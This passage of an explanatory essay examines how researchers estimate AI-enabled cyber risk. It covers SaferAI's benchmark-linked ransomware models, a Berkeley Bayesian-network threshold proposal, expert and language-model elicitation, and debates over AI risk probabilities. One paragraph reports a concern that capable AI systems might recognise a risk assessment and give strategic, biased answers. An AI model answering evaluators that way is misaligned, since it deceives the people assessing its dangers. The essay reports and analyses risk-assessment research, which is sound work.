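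The paired scenarios showed no consistent difference between large and small targets. AI drew more ransomware groups to small firms but hardly any more to large ones. For power companies, the number of attackers grew faster for the large target, but successful attacks grew faster for the small one. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They had human experts estimate uplift in only one scenario, small-business ransomware, and relied on simulated experts for the rest.

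The October 2025 level corresponded to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 55% on Cybench and a 12.5% detection score on BountyBench by OpenAI's Codex. By spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached 100% on Cybench at the first attempt, as AI World reports, and Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark useful for tracking progress. AI has therefore reached, on Cybench, what SaferAI modelled as a future level.

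BountyBench is harder to bring up to date. In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues still gave a top score of at most 5 out of 47. This is apparently the 2025 result again, so the score is poor evidence of what current AI can do. AI has improved quickly on another test they cite, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, completed 11 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished six times out of ten.

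The Cybench node can't register further improvement once an AI model gets full marks. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the research group Epoch AI lists near-saturated benchmarks among the reasons for early confusion about how far Mythos Preview was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. SaferAI's models would need harder indicators and new estimates from the experts to distinguish between such systems.

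### What the models leave out

Each stage in SaferAI's models either succeeds or fails, so the models cannot represent partial success. Real attackers often succeed partly. They may get into a network but leave traces that make later detection more likely, or steal only some of the data they wanted. A partial success early in the attack can change both the chance that later stages succeed and the eventual damage.

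Murray and colleagues also hold defences fixed while attackers improve, because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do. That may be right for a year or two, but the assumption can determine whether the estimated risk rises or falls. Suppose AI raises an attack's chance of success from 10% to 16%. If defenders then use AI to halve the chance of initial access, the chance of success drops to 8%, below the original 10%. The benchmarks have a similar gap. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that cyber evaluations include active defenders, since most current ones test AI against passive, vulnerable systems.

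The models also assume that attackers can use the AI's full capabilities, with no effective safeguards. The modellers suggest adding a fifth factor for the probability that attackers get this access, which would let a developer estimate how much its safeguards reduce risk.

The assumption of independence is harder to fix. The small-business ransomware model has ten uncertain factors (the number of attackers, the number of attempts, six probabilities and two kinds of damage), so there are 45 possible pairwise correlations. Drawing one expert at a time preserves the correlations that arise because some experts are more optimistic than others, and the benchmark nodes capture some more. But the simulation still treats the errors in a single expert's estimates of different factors as unrelated.

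The baseline draws the number of attempts and the success rate separately, even though the two are linked. Murray and colleagues had three rough figures for attempts per group (150, 350 and 400), and they got the two higher ones by dividing a number of successful attacks by a success rate of about 10%. If the true rate is 20%, both figures should halve, and the number of successful attacks stays the same. Ignoring this link makes the losses look more uncertain than they are. For pairs of stages that rely on the same AI, ignoring the correlation probably makes the losses look less uncertain than they are.

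AI may also change who the attackers are. Suppose ten skilled groups succeed in 10% of their attempts, and AI brings in ten weaker groups that succeed in 2%. The number of attackers doubles, but the average success rate falls to 6%, so successful attacks rise by only 20%. An expert who estimates the success rate with the original groups in mind will overstate the loss.

### The Berkeley network for risk thresholds

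Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley, writing in January 2026, start from the decision that a risk estimate should inform. AI developers have published thresholds at which they promise extra safeguards, but many of these depend on words like "meaningful" or "significant" and imply that a model is safe until it crosses a fixed line. Jackson and colleagues want a network that gives the probability that a model has crossed a threshold and updates it as evidence comes in.

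Their sample threshold concerns AI that changes attackers' methods so much that defences can't keep up, or that transforms the threat landscape quickly. They break this down until each variable is something analysts could measure or ask experts about. Nodes for AI capabilities might include how well a model writes and how easily it can use outside tools. Other nodes describe attackers' behaviour, such as the volume of attacks, and defences, such as email filters and staff training. All feed into a final node with states such as low, medium, high and intolerable.

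The group illustrates this with phishing. In its example diagram, whether an employee opens a malicious email depends on nodes that include the AI's command of language and the quality of technical email filtering. The proposal's evidence for such nodes includes an experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues, in which 54% of recipients clicked on a link in fully automated, personalised AI messages, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. The researchers also found that a language model could detect 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms.

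These figures aren't enough to fill in a conditional probability table. Multiplying them suggests that about 1.5% of AI-written messages would both escape detection and get a click, but that assumes that messages that fool the detector are no more persuasive than the rest, and that companies' filters work as well as the language model in the experiment. Trends are just as hard to convert into probabilities. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020. The network needs an estimate of the increase due to AI, but some of this growth may have come before criminals had useful language models.

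The Berkeley proposal gives the structure of a network but not a full set of probabilities, and it doesn't estimate whether any AI model crosses the sample threshold. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method exists for turning evaluation results into probabilities. They also think the network can't settle what counts as intolerable, which is a question for society.

SaferAI's models compare expected losses with and without AI for one kind of attack at a time, and can help a security team decide which stage to defend first. The Berkeley network would combine several kinds of evidence, including evidence about defences, to warn that a threshold is close and to trace the likely causes. It is more ambitious because it needs backward reasoning, which SaferAI's formula does not support, and therefore many more conditional probabilities.

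Estimates of loss can also inform a threshold directly. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if an AI model can carry out a whole network attack by itself, its developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of its level under public release to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This figure depends on the paper's assumptions about attack volumes, success rates and safeguards. Their lowest proposed threshold applies as soon as an AI model can complete the 32-step test at a rate reliably above zero, and doesn't rely on this figure.

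## Where the probabilities come from and how far they can be trusted

No data set links an AI model's score on a hacking benchmark to the number of ransomware groups or to their chance of success. SaferAI therefore asked experts, and later language models, to estimate the link. This approach is based on expert elicitation, a structured way to get probabilities or quantities, with their uncertainty, from people who know the subject. SaferAI follows a version called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert studies the material and answers alone, discusses everyone's answers with the group, then answers again. The organisers combine the second set of answers mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree.

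### A pilot with one attack step

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried IDEA on a single step of an attack, in which a criminal group that has tricked its way into a large company's systems must create and deploy malware. The experts were told that such a group succeeds 25% of the time without AI, a figure that professional forecasters had supplied for another study. For each of five Cybench tasks, they then estimated the group's chances with an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder. The fastest human team took 7 minutes on the easiest task and five and a half hours on the hardest.

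Eleven of the twenty people invited accepted, and seven answered every question. The organisers then discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating. According to the remaining answers, AI available at the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and AI that could solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%.

Much of this spread comes from a disagreement between the pilot's two discussion groups. One group reasoned that many criminals have little technical skill, so AI that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other group thought such puzzles were a poor guide to real malware development, which involves many connected problems at once. On the third task, the three remaining experts in the first group gave final estimates of 32%, 40% and 45%, while the two remaining in the second both gave 30%. With so few people, one conversation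 can shift the result. On the fourth task, one expert moved from 40% to 55% after talking to two colleagues who had started at 55% and 60%.

Participants also asked about details the scenario left out, such as how good the company's defences were and whether the AI could solve the task reliably or only once. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more puzzles of this kind won't help. They suspect that the greatest uncertainty is about which measurements matter for real attacks, and would prefer experiments comparing attackers with and without AI.

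### Nine experts and fifty questions

For the full small-business ransomware model, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The model has ten uncertain factors, each with five benchmark tasks, so every expert answered 50 questions a round. Each answer required a best guess, two limits and a confidence level, so every expert gave 200 numbers a round, plus written reasons. Between rounds, superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) led an online discussion among the experts. Murray and colleagues say the process takes weeks or months, which is a large part of why only one of the nine models has human estimates of uplift.

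The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Probability estimates differed less partly because they can't exceed 100%, so an estimate of 60% can't double, while an estimate of the number of attackers can rise a hundredfold.

A single extreme estimate can therefore pull the average far above what most experts expect. Suppose that eight experts expect losses to triple and the ninth expects them to rise a hundredfold. SaferAI's simulation draws on each expert equally often, so the average would be a nearly fourteenfold increase, which none of the nine expects. The real results are similarly skewed, with the average of the human estimates higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes.

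Murray and colleagues also checked whether the experts' stated uncertainty made sense. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has some reason for doubt, and should usually give a wider range. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. At 0.08, an expert's ranges are hardly any wider when the best guesses are far from the average.

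These correlations suggest that some experts' ranges deserve less trust than others', although they don't measure accuracy, since a lone dissenter could be right and the rest of the group wrong. The simulation nevertheless uses every range as stated. Some answers also looked like mistakes. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

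The baseline figures had even fewer checks. One expert reviewed each model after seeing the finished numbers, which Murray and colleagues acknowledge may have biased the reviewers towards those numbers.

### Language models as experts

SaferAI used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios, prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists. The prompt told the model to break the benchmark task into steps, judge how hard each one is, make a first estimate, work out what its range would imply and then give a final answer. A second round, in which the simulated experts saw the combined answers, made little difference, so the modellers dropped it. A human expert checked all the results for implausible values.

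The modellers could compare human and simulated experts only on small-business ransomware. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human ones. Such gaps compound when the model multiplies its factors. If two quantities are each 70% lower, their product is 9% of what it would have been. For the total increase in risk, the human figure was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one. The comparison doesn't show which estimates are closer to the truth.

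The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. That could be real consensus, or it could be because all five roles run on the same language model and share its training data. However, the simulated experts sometimes estimated a smaller uplift for a harder task, even though the prompt said that the AI could do all the easier tasks too. The modellers suggest the language model may have been responding to how relevant each task was to the attack. The human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising answers.

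Narrow ranges help explain the odd result that AI seemed to reduce the risk of espionage and of ransomware against large firms. Some of the fall came from the reasons the simulated experts gave. They expected the AI of October 2025 to get in the way of skilled attackers or mislead them. But they also tended to replace wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones. Suppose the baseline for some quantity has a best guess of 10 and limits of 1 and 100. By the PERT formula, its mean is

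(1 + 4 × 10 + 100) / 6 = 23.5

If a simulated expert then raises the best guess to 11 but gives limits of 5 and 20, the mean is

(5 + 4 × 11 + 20) / 6 = 11.5

The best guess has gone up by 10%, but the mean has halved. In the espionage model, all four main factors fell. The same effect lowered individual factors in several other scenarios, but increases in other factors outweighed it. It would be fairer to take the baseline and the AI estimate from the same simulated experts, so that a general tendency to give narrow ranges would affect both.

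Using AI to estimate the risk from AI is also somewhat circular. Claude Sonnet 4.5 set the October 2025 level on Cybench in SaferAI's models, so it was in effect estimating the danger of a system like itself. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable systems may recognise when they are part of a risk assessment and give biased or even strategic answers. Policymakers may also trust such estimates less than human ones, even if they are equally accurate. Jackson and colleagues don't reject simulated experts, because human experts are so scarce, but they call for human oversight and much more testing. Comparing language models from different developers would be a simple first step, though it would not reveal a bias that they all share.

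### One large question or many small ones

Critics of SaferAI's approach suggest skipping most of this and instead describing an AI model in detail to security experts and asking them directly how much damage it will do in a year. The experts could then allow for whatever they think matters, including reactions that SaferAI's formula leaves out, such as more criminals taking up an attack that becomes very profitable, or companies spending more on defence as losses mount. The critics also distrust agreement on narrow questions. If experts agree on every small step but would disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and a formula chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement.

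SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to think about. With a broad question, each expert may picture a different scenario, and nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or are answering different questions. A single total also doesn't show where the risk comes from, which a defender needs to know. The researchers concede that combining many narrow estimates could introduce enough error to cancel the benefit.

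The pilot gives each side some support. Two experts misunderstood even a narrow question about one attack step, so a question about total damage would probably cause more confusion. But the experts also disagreed on the answer to the narrow question.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger survey for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asking 272 experts directly about 24 types of AI risk over the next five years. In three rounds, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming no new AI-specific safeguards, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks.

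Saeri and colleagues note that the experts may have imagined different routes to catastrophe, and that some may have focused on money because it is easiest to count. SaferAI wants to avoid this ambiguity. The natural test would be to give one scenario to two separate panels, asking one panel narrow questions and the other to estimate the total. SaferAI had not run such a test when it answered its critics, but it hoped to use direct estimates to check its detailed ones.

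### Do distributions prevent false precision?

A result has false precision if it is more exact than its evidence justifies. Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley argue that a Bayesian network avoids this by representing each variable as a distribution instead of a single score, because distributions "prevent the false precision and overconfidence often found in point estimates".

Distributions help because a reader who is told that an attack step has a 40–65% chance of success will not mistake that for a measured 52%. But somebody has to choose the width of each distribution, and the choice can be as arbitrary as a single number. The smooth final curve shows neither of two problems with SaferAI's ranges. Some of the human experts gave ranges that bore little relation to how far their estimates were from the group's, and the simulated experts' ranges were so narrow that they helped turn a rise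 in estimated risk into a fall.

A range around each input also doesn't cover the possibility that the formula leaves something out. Experts are particularly bad at judging rare, enormous losses, which may account for much of the average loss. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling these rare losses separately.

The Berkeley paper is more cautious elsewhere, saying that the distributions express what experts find plausible and are not calibrated frequencies. It also warns that data on AI-enabled attacks are often unavailable and that industry reports may exaggerate threats to sell products. According to the workshop paper, adding detail under these conditions can create "a false sense of accuracy", because the results become extremely sensitive to poorly supported assumptions. Using a distribution avoids false precision about a single input, such as setting it at exactly 30%, but it does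 not fix the problem of adding many more inputs that nobody can estimate.

The analyst also has to summarise the distribution before comparing it with a risk threshold. Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in the Future Fund's competition, gives 1.6% as the best estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe. But Bates prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, because "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. A threshold for the overall chance of catastrophe should still use the mean, but giving the mean to a decimal place is meaningless if a reasonable change to the width of the input distributions would move it by several percentage points.

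### Should policymakers use the numbers at all?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) describes such figures as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". They accept that waiting for concrete evidence of an existential risk may mean waiting too long, but they argue that governments have to set priorities and don't, for example, spend much effort on the risk of an alien invasion.

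Their objection applies to forecasts of distant, unique or rare events in systems that aren't purely physical. An asteroid's path follows known laws, so astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact even if nothing similar has happened in recorded history. An AI takeover, by contrast, would depend on what companies, governments and future AI systems do. If no such calculation is available, we would expect estimates to vary widely, as those of Carlsmith's reviewers did.

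Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus, disagrees in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman thinks probabilities for these events are useful and can be useful for policy too. One reason is that stating beliefs as probabilities makes people accountable, since others can then track who is usually right about AI progress. Hickman also treats probabilities as a complement to scenario planning, not a replacement for it.

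Scoring forecasters on their past predictions works well for questions that are settled within a year or two. A good record is weaker evidence about takeover forecasts, because someone can be good at predicting benchmark scores and bad at predicting how governments will react to a crisis. A better reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that if forecasts are too unreliable to show that the risk is high, they are also too unreliable to show that it is low enough to ignore, so a government that does nothing is also relying on a guess. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response by the forecasting group AI Futures Project to a later article by the same two critics, similarly objects to labelling some risks "speculative" and then giving them low priority.

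Their criticism is strongest against a single probability of extinction by a distant date, particularly when that number is the main argument for a costly policy. It is weaker against SaferAI's cyber models, because cyberattacks are common and some of the estimates could eventually be checked.

### Claiming less

Modellers can reduce false precision by reporting less exact results. Workshop participants saw value in combining many weak sources of evidence to get estimates that are at least the right order of magnitude. Saeri and colleagues use a similarly coarse scale, with five levels of harm, but they warn that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across the 10% line. Their survey also gives a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for its estimate that dangerous AI capabilities will cause a catastrophe. A larger panel would narrow that interval without correcting any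 mistake the experts share.

Rankings may be more reliable than totals. Two models could produce very different estimates of annual damage and still give the same answer about which of three safeguards would reduce it most, which the workshop paper describes as an encouraging sign. In SaferAI's comparison, people and simulated experts gave similar probabilities, so a ranking of attack stages probably depends less on who made the estimates than a comparison between a stage and the number of attackers does. Rankings can also depend on the measure. In the survey, dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers tie for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5, but the estimated chance of catastrophe is 21.5% for the first and 16.6% for the second.

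The workshop paper also recommends building several models with different assumptions. If the models agree, confidence should rise, and if they don't, the differences show which assumptions matter. Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. AI risk modellers mostly can't do this yet because they have few outcomes to compare their models with. Agreement is also weaker evidence if the models rely on the same people. David Manheim, Malcolm Murray and Krystal Jackson were lead authors on the MTAIR, SaferAI and Berkeley work respectively, and all three co-wrote the survey. Many of the survey's co-authors also served on its panel.

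Sensitivity analysis of SaferAI's models shows that all four main factors contribute similarly to the uncertainty, so better data on only one of them would leave most of the uncertainty. The workshop paper suggests recording the assumption and evidence behind each number, so that modellers know what to revise when a much more capable AI model comes out.

### Checking the models against events

The Berkeley paper proposes a set of validity tests adapted from work by Pitchforth and Mengersen. They ask whether a network:

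- matches established descriptions of how attacks unfold
- looks right to specialists
- covers everything relevant to the threshold
- agrees with other measures of risk, such as exercises in which testers attack a system
- predicts new incidents

A network could pass the first three tests even if its probabilities were badly wrong. SaferAI's ransomware model should do well on the first test, since its stages come from a standard catalogue of attacks. Its phishing model would have trouble with the third because it has no benchmark for deception.

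The last test is the most convincing and the hardest to carry out. Victims often hide attacks, published estimates of damage vary widely, and public lists of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI helped to find or exploit them. As more criminals use AI, researchers also have fewer attacks without AI to use as a baseline.

The workshop paper reports no comparison between SaferAI's forecasts and attack data from 2026. A rise in AI-aided attacks would not by itself confirm the models, because almost any forecast that AI will help criminals implies an increase, and a count of attacks doesn't show how many succeeded or what they cost. The small-business ransomware model covers only one narrow kind of attack. To test it, researchers would have to count those attacks separately, find out which attackers used AI and how capable it was, and allow for any improvement in defences.

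Testing individual parts of a risk model is more practical. Researchers could give some novice hackers access to an AI system and others none, set both groups the same task, and compare the difference in success with the experts' estimate for that stage. They should do this before adding the new data to the risk model, or the comparison would no longer be a test. But nobody can run a realistic trial with a state's best hackers, and a trial can only measure the effect of AI that already exists.
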